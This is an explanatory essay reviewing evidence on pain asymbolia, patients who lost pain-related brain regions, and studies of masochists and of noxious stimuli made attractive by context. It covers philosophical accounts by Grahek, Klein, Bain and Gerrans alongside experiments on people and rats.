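In 1965, the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed a mechanism that could explain why some patients feel pain but do not mind it. Signals from the body reach the secondary somatosensory cortex, which passes them through the back of the insula to the amygdala and other parts of the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion. Damage to the insula would cut this route, so the patient would still feel a sharp prick on the hand, but the limbic system would not receive the information that normally makes the prick distressing. Berthier and his team adopted this explanation because all six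 of their patients had damage to the insula.

The same kind of damage might explain why the patients ignored a raised hammer. Griffith and Kind cite recordings from monkeys in which cells in and near the insula responded to noxious stimuli, and some also responded to things the animal saw. Damage there could keep both visual and pain signals from reaching the limbic system.

But the patients' damage was on one side of the brain, and they were indifferent to pain on both sides of the body. The undamaged half should still have been able to connect sensation with emotion, at least for the opposite hand. Perhaps sudden damage to one insula temporarily disrupts the other, but that would be an addition to Geschwind's theory.

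The back of the insula also probably does more than pass a finished sensation on to the limbic system. Bergeron and colleagues describe a study in which doctors electrically stimulated 4,160 points in the brains of people with epilepsy. Only 60 points produced pain, concentrated in the back of the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. If the insula helps to produce the sensation of pain, damage to it should change the sensation as well as the emotion.

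The theory also does not explain why the patients did not flinch. The withdrawal reflex does not need the brain, so a break between two brain regions should leave it intact. Either the damaged brain was suppressing the reflex, or the examiners did not count small twitches like Anna H.'s as withdrawal.

### Pain without painfulness, or a body that no longer matters?

Philosophers took up these cases after Nikola Grahek discussed them in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. Grahek held that normal pain has a sensory part and a further part that makes it unpleasant and prompts people to act. In asymbolia, he argued, only the sensory part remains, so patients have "pain without painfulness". This explains why they say they are in pain but aren't bothered by it and don't grimace or pull away.

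Bain (2014) points out in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that if these patients' pain is not unpleasant, that does not explain their indifference to threats. One of Stengel's later patients recognised the horn of a lorry heading straight for him but did not get out of its way. He would have had a good reason to move even if being hit would not have felt unpleasant, just as people born without pain still try to avoid injury. Brain damage that cut off his hearing from his emotions might explain why the horn did not frighten him, but it would not explain why patients ignore spoken warnings, because someone who believes she is about to be injured can decide to move without first feeling afraid.

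In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein therefore argues that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On this view, they ignore both a burn and the threat of a hammer because damage to their bodies no longer matters to them. Klein compares the condition to depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves.

His explanation draws on his view that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, such as "keep weight off that ankle". Griffith and Kind report that he compares the patient to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" but does not realise the order is meant for them. The patient likewise receives the command but does not treat it as a reason to act.

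This single explanation covers the indifference to pain, sights, sounds and words, and people who don't care about their bodies lack the usual reason not to stick needles into themselves. Bain accepts that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but he doesn't think this can explain why they put up with pain. Unpleasant pain gives people a reason to want it to stop, even if they don't care about the body part that hurts. Someone waiting to have a rotten tooth pulled may not care what happens to the tooth, but will still want the toothache to end. If the patients' pain is unpleasant, it is hard to see why they don't try to escape it, or why they say it doesn't bother them.

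Bain takes Klein to be saying that the pain is still unpleasant. But Griffith and Kind describe a version of Klein's view that distinguishes the command from suffering, which is a person's negative feelings about the command. Klein could then say that patients receive the command without suffering from it, which would answer much of Bain's objection. This would also bring him closer to Grahek, since both would say that the patients lack something that normally makes pain bad.

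Bain's own account combines the two ideas. He thinks an unpleasant pain presents damage to the body as bad. Damage can only seem bad in this way to people who care about their bodies, just as a rock falling towards a vase only frightens someone who cares about the vase. The patients no longer care about their bodies, so they feel the damage but it does not seem bad to them, and the pain is not unpleasant. This also explains why they ignore threats such as hammers and lorries.

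Bain's theory accounts for more of the observations than Grahek's view does, and it explains the missing withdrawal, which Klein's original argument did not. It also predicts that only people who care about their bodies can find pain unpleasant. People who are suicidal seem to be counterexamples, but Bain replies that they still care about their bodies and act against that care. Thirst is harder for him to explain, because one of Schilder and Stengel's patients still drank when thirsty, although the theory suggests that thirst should stop being unpleasant too. Bain suggests that caring about damage might be separate from caring about the body's needs. That is possible, but his only evidence for it is the case it is meant to explain.

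The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont has proposed other counterexamples to the link between pain and bodily care. Klein considers these counterexamples weak in *Pain, care, and the body*.

Klein and Bain also both face the problem that the main evidence for patients' lack of care about their bodies is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Signs of indifference in other situations would support their accounts. Berthier's patients did seem unconcerned about their condition, but people with brain damage are often unaware of what they have lost, so this may have had nothing to do with whether they cared about their bodies.

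### Pain that belongs to nobody

Klein's comparison of asymbolia with depersonalization also fits poorly with evidence from the brain. Researchers often trace depersonalization to low activity in the front of the insula, which dulls emotion, but asymbolia seems to follow damage to the back of the insula. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, tries to reconcile Klein's view with the older idea that patients lose the emotional response to pain.

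He suggests that the brain uses a model of the self to coordinate the processes that keep the body alive. The back of the insula combines basic signals about the body, such as blood pressure, hydration and damage, and attributes them to a single bodily self. The front of the insula then connects these signals with the person's emotions and goals. For example, an abdominal cramp can feel like ordinary effort to someone doing sit-ups but terrify someone who fears a miscarriage.

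On this account, the basic bodily signals are intact in depersonalization, but the front of the insula does not give them their usual emotional significance. In asymbolia, the process fails at an earlier step. The brain registers the damage but does not attribute it to the bodily self, so it does not work out what the damage means for the person, and the person feels no distress. If so, Klein and Grahek would both be right, Klein that the patients are detached from their pain and Grahek that the emotion is missing.

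The theory fits the disturbed sense of the body that was common among Berthier's patients. It explains the lorry case less well, because the sound of a horn does not come from damaged tissue. Gerrans would need to say that the faulty model of the body also affects how patients judge threats from outside. That is plausible, but it goes beyond his explanation of how they process pain signals.

There is also little direct evidence that the patients feel their pain is not their own. The clearest description Gerrans quotes is of a pain that feels "as if it were somebody else's", but it comes from a person with depersonalization. Anna H., who had aphasia, said that the stimulus had hurt *her*, and she rubbed the right spot. Her wording was only an ordinary turn of phrase, but it gives no sign that she thought the pain was someone else's.

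### How reliable are the cases?

All these arguments depend on very few patients. Bergeron and colleagues put the number of reported cases at about 30. Schilder and Stengel's eleven patients and Berthier's six would make up more than half. Schilder thought the condition was common and that doctors missed it because they blamed it on inattention or language problems. Jahn and Steinberg consider this possible, but also suggest Schilder may have been so struck by Anna H. that he saw asymbolia in patients with other problems.

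Many of the patients had trouble understanding speech. Griffith and Kind argue that this makes the patients' reports of pain unreliable, especially when the examiner's question suggested the answer. When one patient in the 1928 paper was asked whether a prick to her hand hurt, she said it did, but that she did not know what it was and that perhaps her heart hurt. In a later group of ten patients, five recovered from asymbolia as their language improved. A patient who cannot understand speech may also ignore a spoken threat for that reason alone.

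Some patients said they felt no pain at all. Griffith and Kind cite a 1948 study by Rubins and Friedman in which two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. One of them could tell sharp from dull. The two patients had few or no language problems, so their reports should be easier to trust than most. These reports count against the idea that everyone with asymbolia feels pain. Schilder and Stengel also had two patients who remembered the examiners trying to hurt them but said they had not felt the pain.

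Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is a symptom that occurs in several conditions, rather than a distinct condition, and that philosophers should stop using it as evidence about pain. Duval and Klein reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (2025) that the reasons for rejecting the usual view are relatively weak.

Language problems cannot explain everything, because they do not stop people pulling a hand out of a flame or ducking away from a hammer. Problems with movement do not easily explain Anna H.'s behaviour either, because her apraxia soon improved while her indifference to pain continued. The evidence that the patients did not avoid painful stimuli is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they felt. Some may have felt pain without minding it, while others may have felt only a sharp touch, like the children with no working Nav1.7 who could feel a thumbnail pressing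 into a fingertip.

The location of the damage is uncertain as well. Schilder and Stengel blamed part of the left parietal lobe, whereas later researchers have focused on the insula. Most of the lesions covered several regions. Damage to the back of the insula can also cause pain. Bergeron and colleagues mention five people who developed constant pain after strokes in this area, even though their skin had become less sensitive to heat and painful stimuli. It is unclear why similar damage has such different effects.

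Feinstein and colleagues, writing in 2015, add that Berthier's patients were tested soon after their strokes and that no later study had reproduced the link between insula damage and asymbolia. A sudden injury can disrupt parts of the brain far from the damaged area, and some patients recover. The early tests may therefore reflect the short-term effects of the stroke rather than what the insula normally does.

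### Roger, who lost the insula and still suffers

If the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala make pain unpleasant, someone who has lost all three should not mind it. Feinstein and colleagues tested this on a man they call Roger, who was 55 when the study appeared. A herpes infection of the brain at age 28 had destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. The infection left him with severe memory loss and no sense of smell or taste, but his intelligence and language were normal.

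On four days, Roger put one hand into circulating water at 0°C. A curtain hid the water, and he did not know whether it would be cold or comfortably warm. In two of the cold trials he continuously rated how strong the pain was, and in the other two how unpleasant it was. The team repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because his memory was poor.

His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three of the cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His face showed about as much pain as healthy men's, his heart beat faster, and he complained loudly, shouting "I want it out!" in one trial. He showed no sign of pain in the warm water.

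The healthy men were 29 on average, so Roger's pain may not have been excessive for his age. But he plainly felt pain and hated it. In an interview, he also explained the difference between how painful something is and how much it bothers him. He has diabetes, and said that pricking his finger for a blood test is painful but bothers him less because he has to do it.

Roger's case is strong evidence that a person can find pain unpleasant without these three regions. It is especially hard for Gerrans to explain, because Roger has lost the back of the insula on both sides, yet he wanted *his* hand out of the water. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions may normally help to control pain, and that losing them left Roger less able to do so. This could also explain why damage to the insula makes some people indifferent to pain and others hypersensitive to it.

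The damaged regions may still play a part in healthy people. His brain had nearly three decades to reorganise itself after the infection, and other regions may have taken over. He still has his thalamus, primary somatosensory cortex and most of his brainstem, any of which might contribute. Berthier's patients had no time for this kind of recovery, so both sets of results could be right. The insula might normally help to make pain unpleasant, but other parts of the brain might be able to do so too.

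### Unpleasantness without a clear sensation

Ploner (1999) tested a man who disliked the feeling of heat on his left hand but could not recognise it as pain, which is roughly the opposite of asymbolia. Grahek used this case alongside asymbolia to argue that each of the two parts of pain can occur without the other.

The comparison is inexact because the man had also lost much of his sense of position in that hand, and could not keep a finger in the right place for a device that timed his reactions. His damage therefore affected bodily sensation in general, and he may have had an unpleasant feeling with poor information about its source rather than the unpleasant part of a normal pain. Even so, his case counts against the idea that unpleasantness is a judgement people make after recognising a pain.

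*Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four patients with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if they were in pain but reported no pain, although they were fully alert. The seizures were centred on the back of the insula and the cortex next to it, roughly the area that Berthier and his team linked to asymbolia. The patients may have had an unpleasant feeling that they did not recognise as pain, or the seizures may have triggered the behaviour without any feeling.

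### Lobotomy and cingulotomy

Surgeons have sometimes used lobotomy, which cuts connections between the front of the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, as a last resort for chronic pain. Many patients said afterwards that the pain was as strong as before but no longer troubled them. This resembles asymbolia, but unlike people with that condition, they still winced at new pains and pulled away from them. Gerrans notes that their reactions were often exaggerated.

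Bain infers that lobotomy made patients less anxious about their chronic pain without making the pain itself less unpleasant. A cancer patient may suffer partly because the pain is a reminder of the disease and has no end. Without those worries, the patient may say that the pain no longer matters, even though it still feels bad from moment to moment. According to *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, people with asymbolia would pull away from pinches and pricks if they found them unpleasant.

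The withdrawal could be just a spinal reflex, but the wincing is better evidence that the pain was unpleasant, because that reflex does not move the face. But some of the frontal lobe surgery patients Casey described no longer seemed to find a pinprick unpleasant. The operations varied, and doctors rarely asked patients to rate the strength and unpleasantness of pain separately, so lobotomy may have removed the unpleasantness for some patients and only the worry for others.

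Cingulotomy is a more limited operation that destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Feinstein and colleagues report that in early studies, most patients still felt pain after the operation but were less anxious and distressed. Those studies had poor controls and did not measure responses to a standard painful stimulus. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year. They dwelt on their pain less, but most still had a lot of it.

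Only two studies had measured how a patient responded to painful heat or cold after a cingulotomy. In both, the patient rated it as stronger and more unpleasant than before the operation. This fits Roger's strong reaction to cold water, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the operation removed the unpleasant part of pain. Two patients are too few to settle the matter, but their ratings suggest that someone can be less distressed by pain without finding it less unpleasant.

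### Opioids and hypnosis

People who take morphine sometimes say they still have the pain but no longer care about it. Gerrans cites brain scans showing that a low dose of an opioid reduced activity in the amygdala, the front of the insula and the cingulate cortex without altering the sensory side of pain. This suggests the drug affects unpleasantness first. But Roger lacks nearly all of that tissue and still suffers, so lower activity there cannot by itself show that someone suffers less. Klein and Duval also remark that people on strong opioids may not be good at describing their own experience.

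Hypnosis avoids some of these problems. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised healthy volunteers, exposed them to painful heat and suggested that it would feel more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of how unpleasant the pain was changed more than their ratings of how strong it was, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness ratings.

Volunteers under hypnosis may say what they think the hypnotist wants to hear, but the change in brain activity makes it less likely that this fully explains their ratings. The volunteers had no brain damage or trouble with language, and they rated the pain's strength and unpleasantness separately, which few of the patients with asymbolia could have done reliably. The experiment is therefore better evidence than most of the clinical cases that the two can vary separately.

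However, a person who finds the same heat less unpleasant may still find it unpleasant, so this difference of degree doesn't rule out the claim that pain is always unpleasant. A clear counterexample would be someone who feels strong pain and doesn't mind it at all. Some patients with asymbolia may be like this, but the evidence about what they feel is too poor for us to be sure. Doctors could improve it by finding patients whose language is intact, asking them to rate both the strength and the unpleasantness of their pain, and testing them again months after the injury.

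## Masochists, and whether anyone is born feeling pain as pleasure

Masochists seek out pain and enjoy it, usually during sex, but they like only some pains in some settings. Some people imagine that a masochist's brain swaps pain and pleasure, so that a whipping feels much like a caress, but nobody seems to have documented anyone born with such a brain. Such a person would be a clearer exception to the rule that pain is unpleasant than any patient with asymbolia, because they would enjoy strong pain and could describe it without language problems.

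### What a reversed person would be like

Someone born feeling pain as pleasure would still have to detect harmful stimuli normally. They would notice heat turning from warm to burning at about the usual temperature, and would rate its strength much as other people do. Otherwise they might simply feel less pain, as Jo Cameron seems to.

They would also have to enjoy pain in every setting, including at the dentist, and not only when they had chosen it. Every kind of pain would have to feel good, including toothache, cramp and a broken ankle.

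Two of Schilder and Stengel's patients with asymbolia seemed almost to welcome pain. But both became this way as adults, after brain damage, and they may have stopped minding pain without enjoying it.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that the condition is extremely rare or does not exist. Doctors notice children with congenital insensitivity to pain because of their injuries, and a child who enjoyed burns would probably have even more of them. But a toddler cannot explain why she keeps touching the stove, so a doctor might mistake her condition for insensitivity to pain or self-harm.

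### Laser pain with masochistic pictures

*Contextual modulation of pain in masochists* (Kamping, Andoh and colleagues, 2016) tested whether masochists feel pain differently from other people. It compared 16 masochists with 16 controls of similar age and education. To take part, the masochists had to involve real pain, for example from flogging, in more than half of their sex life, and none of them had a current mental disorder.

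A laser fired very short pulses of heat at the back of the left hand. The team set its strength separately for each person, aiming for a pain rating of 3 to 4 out of 10. In a brain scanner, participants received ten pulses, two seconds apart, either without a picture or while looking at a neutral, positive, negative or masochistic one. They then rated how strong and how unpleasant the pain had been. These were the average ratings out of 10 without pictures and with the masochistic ones:

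| | Masochists | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength, no picture | 2.42 | 2.95 |
| Unpleasantness, no picture | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| Strength, masochistic picture | 2.18 | 3.52 |
| Unpleasantness, masochistic picture | 1.59 | 3.24 |

The masochists and the controls did not differ significantly without pictures, and the neutral, positive and negative pictures affected both groups' pain in much the same way. The masochists reported significantly weaker and less unpleasant pain than the controls only when the pictures were masochistic.

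The masochists found the laser about as unpleasant as the controls did unless the right kind of picture was on the screen. This is evidence against masochists' brains being wired to turn all pain into pleasure, because then the laser should have felt good whatever the picture.

The result is less striking as evidence that masochists can reduce their pain. With the masochistic pictures, the masochists rated the pain's strength 0.2 points lower than with no pictures, while the controls rated it 0.6 points higher, which widened the gap between the groups by 0.8 points. For unpleasantness, the masochists' ratings fell about as much as the controls' rose. The controls disliked the masochistic pictures, rating them 3.4 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), while the masochists rated them 6.2. Much of the effect may therefore be the ordinary influence of mood on pain, because the two groups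 felt differently about the pictures.

### What the scans showed

When pain accompanied masochistic pictures, no brain region was significantly less active in the masochists than in the controls, and reward areas such as the ventral striatum were not more active. The team had expected the pictures to suppress activity in the masochists' insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and thought the reward areas might become more active.

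The masochists had more activity than the controls in the parietal operculum, the fold of cortex that contains the secondary somatosensory cortex. As activity there rose, activity in the insula on both sides tended to fall in the masochists, but not in the controls. Kamping and colleagues suggest that the operculum weakens the emotional side of pain before it reaches the insula, and cite asymbolia in support.

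The evidence for this explanation is weak. Opposite changes in two regions do not show that one is suppressing the other, and Roger, who lost most of his insula, still hated the cold water. The ratings also do not show that the masochists' emotional response changed separately from the sensation, because those who rated the pain as stronger nearly always rated it as more unpleasant (a correlation of 0.92).

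Kamping and colleagues think that masochists learn to respond this way. The longer participants had been interested in masochism, the less active their cingulate cortex and several motor and frontal areas were when they felt pain while viewing masochistic pictures. However, those with longer experience did not report significantly less pain. Participants said their interest had begun between the ages of 7 and 36, and at 17 on average. Someone born enjoying all pain would presumably have noticed it earlier, but an interest that appears in adolescence can still have inborn causes.

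### Masochists who enjoyed pain in a laboratory

An earlier, smaller study suggests that masochists can enjoy pain without erotic pictures. Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, also used laser pulses on the hand, and analysed data from nine masochists and nine matched controls. Participants rated the pulses from −10 (extremely unpleasant) to +10 (highly pleasant). The masochists averaged +4.5 and the controls −1.5. The masochists still found the pulses painful, rating the pain 3.1 out of 10. Controls rated it about 4.3, but the difference was not significant.

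This seems to conflict with the later study, in which masochists found laser pain without pictures about as unpleasant as other people did. One reason may be that Kamping and colleagues' unpleasantness scale started at zero, so participants could not use it to report enjoying the pulses. Both results could be right if the masochists in that study found the pulses both mildly unpleasant and pleasant.

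The laboratory itself may also have been a masochistic setting. The participants, most of whom Pollok's team recruited through internet forums, had agreed to let strangers hurt them. They may have found that exciting, or they may have given the answers they thought a masochist should give.

Pollok and colleagues also measured how the brain responds to a touch that comes half a second after a painful pulse. Pain normally strengthens a late part of the response in the primary somatosensory cortex, perhaps because it puts the brain on alert. This late response rose by about 45% in both groups, so by this measure the masochists' brains reacted normally to pain. But when a painless touch was repeated, their response did not weaken the second time, unlike that of the controls.

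Neither study shows that masochists feel all pain as pleasure. The pulses were brief and harmless, and participants had agreed to them, so enjoying them is little evidence of how a masochist would feel about a broken leg.

### Pain thresholds and everyday pain

Several studies have found that masochists need a stronger stimulus before they feel pain. In Pollok's study, masochists had higher thresholds for laser pain than controls. *Attitudes and emotions towards pain and sensitivity to painful stimuli* (Defrin and colleagues, 2015) reports higher thresholds for pressure pain, measured at two places on the body, in 17 people who regularly take part in masochistic activities than in 17 controls. But Kamping and colleagues found no significant difference in thresholds for laser pain.

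For *Beyond pain* (2022), Wuyts, De Neef and colleagues recruited 35 couples who practise BDSM, which includes consensual bondage, dominance and submission, and sadomasochism. They measured the couples' pain thresholds before and after a session and compared them with those of people who had no interest in BDSM. In *BDSM*, a summary of this research, Wuyts reports that the practitioners had higher thresholds overall. The submissive partners' thresholds rose further for a while after the session. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol and of endocannabinoids, a group of molecules that includes anandamide, also rose.

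The studies do not show whether people with high thresholds are drawn to masochism or whether practice raises the threshold. In either case, a higher threshold means that pain starts later, which is different from enjoying it.

Reports conflict on how masochists experience everyday pain. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* states that practitioners get no pleasure from back pain or a broken limb and find them as uncomfortable as anyone else does. *Pain for pain* states that masochists still find everyday pain pleasurable, although not rewarding. *Gaining the Upper Hand* (Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Defrin's results differently, stating that the masochists found everyday pain as unpleasant as the controls did but reported more pleasure from it. They may still have felt little pleasure, since most people presumably get almost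 none from such pain.

Vetterlein and colleagues' own survey makes a general reversal look even less likely. They compared 214 people who had a sadomasochistic preference with 214 of similar age and sex who did not. The two groups gave almost the same average ratings, 3.84 and 3.96 out of 10, for how much 14 everyday situations would hurt. Excluding people who preferred only the dominant role made no difference.

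In the same survey, 47% of the people with a sadomasochistic preference had chronic pain, compared with 29% of the others. They reported about as much stress from everyday pain as the other group did, which suggests that they do not enjoy all pain. Vetterlein and colleagues suggest that some of them use sadomasochism to cope with chronic pain, perhaps because a short, chosen pain distracts from it or triggers the release of natural opioids. But the survey cannot show whether the chronic pain or the sadomasochism came first, and many participants came from a dating site or a university, so the percentages may not apply to the wider population.

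### Chillies, loose teeth and marathons

People who would not call themselves masochists also enjoy some kinds of pain. In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure*, Klein (2014) lists wiggling a loose tooth, pressing on a bruise, having a deep massage, eating very hot chillies, getting a tattoo and running a marathon. He also includes activities that cause painful emotions, such as brooding over an ex-lover or watching a frightening film.

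The psychologist Paul Rozin, who studied how people come to like chillies, called this kind of enjoyment "benign masochism". In his view, knowing they are safe lets people enjoy a sensation that their body treats as a threat. A chilli, for example, excites nociceptors without burning the mouth.

Klein therefore thinks it is a mistake to divide people into those who like pain and those who do not. Most people like a few pains, and sexual masochists usually like only very specific ones. A man who enjoys a whipping may hate having a tooth drilled. Sexual arousal, the usual explanation, does not cover every case, because some people who describe themselves as asexual enjoy being whipped or spanked.

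### Four ways to understand enjoyed pain

Enjoying pain seems puzzling for three reasons. If pain is unpleasant by definition, as the IASP holds, an experience that isn't unpleasant cannot be pain. If the experience is unpleasant, it is hard to see why anyone would want it. And it may be impossible for an experience to be both pleasant and unpleasant, because the two seem to be opposites, like hot and cold.

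One explanation is that masochists feel less pain than observers assume. Sexual arousal can reduce pain, and *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* cites an experiment in which vaginal stimulation to the point of orgasm doubled women's pain thresholds. This would explain how people tolerate being whipped, but not why they want to be, because if arousal removed the pain completely, they would have no reason to prefer whipping to a gentle touch.

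Alternatively, the pain may stay unpleasant but lead to something pleasant. Pain can release endorphins, natural opioids that cause mild euphoria, and fear can increase sexual excitement. Some masochists may enjoy the fantasy that another person has complete power over them, which real suffering makes more convincing. Klein accepts that such explanations cover some cases. But people who endure pain only for a reward would normally be happy to get the reward without it, whereas some masochists pay a sex worker more for a whipping than for sex alone. A child wiggling a loose tooth also does not seem to want anything besides the pain.

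A variant of this idea is that people enjoy a larger experience that includes the pain. A runner may enjoy the whole marathon, including the sore legs, and the philosopher Fred Feldman suggests that masochists take pleasure in the fact that they are in pain. Klein objects that a patient who feared an amputation might wake up delighted that her leg hurts, because it means she still has the leg. She would be pleased to be in pain without enjoying how it feels. *The importance of context* (Leknes, Berna and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that volunteers rated moderate pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain.

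A third possibility is that the pain is pleasant and unpleasant at the same time. Klein holds this view of the cases that other explanations don't cover. It requires that the same experience can be both, or at least that pleasantness and unpleasantness apply to different features of it.

Finally, the person might feel the sensory component of pain with pleasure instead of the usual unpleasantness. Only this possibility would contradict the claim that whatever people feel as pain is unpleasant. It would also be the closest to the popular idea of a masochist, though the pleasure would be limited to certain pains in certain settings.

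The laser studies cannot show which explanation is right. Kamping and colleagues asked only about unpleasantness, and Pollok and colleagues used a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. A rating of +4.5 on that scale could come from someone who found the pulses purely pleasant, or very pleasant and slightly unpleasant. Researchers could tell these apart by asking people to rate pleasure and unpleasantness separately.

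### Pleasure at the edge of what is bearable

Klein thinks people enjoy pain when it is close to the most they can bear. A child pushes a loose tooth until it hurts almost too much, lets go, and does it again. Chilli lovers want a burn that is almost too strong. He also cites a BDSM manual that tells beginners to strike hard enough to make the other person gasp, but not so hard that the person pulls away.

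Klein describes the experience in three layers. The first is a bodily sensation, such as the sting of a slap. The second is its painfulness, by which Klein means the quality of hurting that it shares with grief and extreme hunger. This is close to what pain researchers call unpleasantness. The third is the pleasure the person takes in this painfulness because it is on the edge of being unbearable. The sting can therefore be unpleasant and pleasant at the same time.

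Being at the limit of what one can bear is not always enjoyable. A visitor to a grim museum may see as many horrors as she can stand without enjoying any of it. Klein gives several reasons why being at the limit can be enjoyable. The experience may be new, as it is for a child learning to control her reactions to pain. A dancer or runner may take pride in self-control, and a lover may enjoy trusting someone to go that far and no further. People may also feel they are growing as they learn to bear more.

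Klein argues that these are reasons for the pleasure, not what the person enjoys. Klein likes a statue of a camel partly because of its defiant pose and glaze, but it is the statue he likes. Similarly, a child may enjoy the ache of a loose tooth *because* it is new, without thinking about novelty.

Vetterlein and colleagues' survey gives the self-control explanation some support. People with a sadomasochistic preference were more likely to see pain as a challenge, scoring 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.63 for the others. This attitude remained a strong predictor of the preference after the researchers accounted for chronic pain, pain sensitivity and thrill-seeking. But people who enjoy pain for some other reason might also come to see it as a challenge.

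Klein's account does not easily explain why people enjoy mild pain. Pollok's masochists rated the pulses as clearly pleasant, yet their average pain was only 3.1 out of 10, far below the worst they could imagine and probably far below the most they could bear. Many people also like a mildly hot curry or a gentle press on a bruise. Klein could answer that these pains are not unpleasant enough to count, since he agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that a minor pain, such as a needle drawn lightly across the skin, need not be unpleasant. But then some pains would be pleasant without also being unpleasant, which his account was meant to avoid.

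His examples also have a simpler explanation. People may enjoy a burn or an ache more as it gets stronger, until it becomes too much. They would then keep it just below that point even if they took no pleasure in being near their limit. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving people the same chilli sauce while leading them to believe either that it is close to the strongest they can take or that it is fairly mild. If Klein is right, they should enjoy it more when they think they are near their limit.

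## Experiments that made noxious stimulation attractive

Masochists choose their pain and may differ from other people in many ways, so it is hard to tell why they enjoy it. Experimenters can instead study people or animals with no special liking for pain, keeping the noxious stimulus the same while changing something else. In several such experiments, the subjects rated the stimulus as pleasant or moved towards it.

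The stimulus may have hurt less, it may have hurt as much as ever while something drove the subjects towards it, or it may have felt good. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls being driven towards something "wanting" and enjoying it "liking". He and a colleague proposed in 1993 that people with an addiction can want a drug without liking it.

### The same heat as bad luck and good luck

Leknes and colleagues heated the left arms of 16 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. They first found the temperatures that each person felt as warm, moderately painful and intensely painful, which averaged 39.4°C, 48.9°C and 53.3°C.

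Each volunteer took part in two sessions. In one, a green screen signaled a warm stimulus, which followed half of the time. The other half of the time, an arrow pointed up and the volunteer received four seconds of moderately painful heat, the worse of the two outcomes. In the other session, a red screen signaled intense heat. Half of the time, an arrow then pointed down and the volunteer received the same moderately painful heat, which was now the better outcome.

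After each stimulus, the volunteers rated how they felt about the outcome, from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive), and what the sensation was like, from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). After each session, they also rated how painful each kind of stimulus had been on average, with higher numbers meaning more pain.

| | Feeling about the outcome | Sensation | Painfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
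| Warmth | +2.6 | +2.6 | 1.0 |
| Moderate heat, worse outcome | −0.8 | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| Moderate heat, better outcome | +2.3 | +1.1 | 3.4 |
| Intense heat | −2.6 | −4.0 | 8.9 |

The volunteers felt better about the outcome, and their average rating of the sensation also moved to the pleasant side. If they had only been pleased with the outcome, like Klein's patient who was glad that her leg hurt, the sensation should have stayed painful. The more their feeling about the outcome improved, the more their rating of the heat tended to shift towards pleasant (a correlation of 0.70). Relief may have made the heat feel better, or the volunteers may have found it hard to rate the sensation and the outcome separately.

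The sensation ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If they followed a bell curve, about five of the 16 people still found the heat more painful than pleasant.

### Did the heat just hurt less?

The volunteers said the moderate heat was less painful when it was the better outcome, which could explain most of the change in its sensation rating. In the other three rows of the table, the sensation rating falls by roughly 0.8 or 0.9 points for each extra point of painfulness. If that pattern held, a stimulus with a painfulness of 3.4 would get a sensation rating of about +0.5. The actual rating was +1.1, so reduced pain would account for nearly three quarters of the shift from −1.2.

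This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the painfulness ratings are an imperfect measure of how strong the heat felt. The volunteers gave them from memory at the end of each session, and enjoying the heat might have led them to rate it as less painful. They may also have compared it with the session's other stimulus, so that 49°C seemed mild next to 53°C.

Like the scale that Pollok and colleagues used with masochists, the sensation scale cannot record pain and pleasure separately. Leknes and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may have had mixed feelings, but argue that the scale captures the overall balance, which is what matters when someone has to choose between approaching and avoiding.

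The physiological measurements were consistent with reduced pain. Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, increased less in response to the moderate heat when it was the better outcome. The increase was about the same as for harmless warmth in the other session. But skin conductance reflects how much a stimulus matters to someone, not whether it is pleasant. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex were also less active, although the team found this only in small areas they had chosen in advance, not in a search of the whole brain.

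That search did find more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, two areas at the front of the brain that respond to rewards. The activity may reflect pleasure in the heat or just relief at the good news, because the arrow appeared just as the heat began. The volunteers whose feelings improved most had the largest increase in activity in the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem area that helps turn pain signals up or down.

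The experiment therefore mainly shows that a better context reduces pain. The better context may also have made some of the remaining pain pleasant, but the ratings cannot establish that.

### Rats that kept returning to an electric shock

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out an object that hurt them. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive channel into nerve cells in the central amygdala, a region that helps give rewards and threats their importance. Laser light sent through an implanted optic fibre could then make these cells fire. Each rat went into a chamber with a metal rod that gave it a shock of up to 0.5 milliamps when it touched the rod. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod.

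Control rats, whose cells lacked the light-sensitive channel, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. They often kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with predators and other threats. The rats with working channels startled and pulled back at each shock, but usually returned within seconds or minutes. They sniffed the rod, and many chewed it, which gave them shocks in the mouth.

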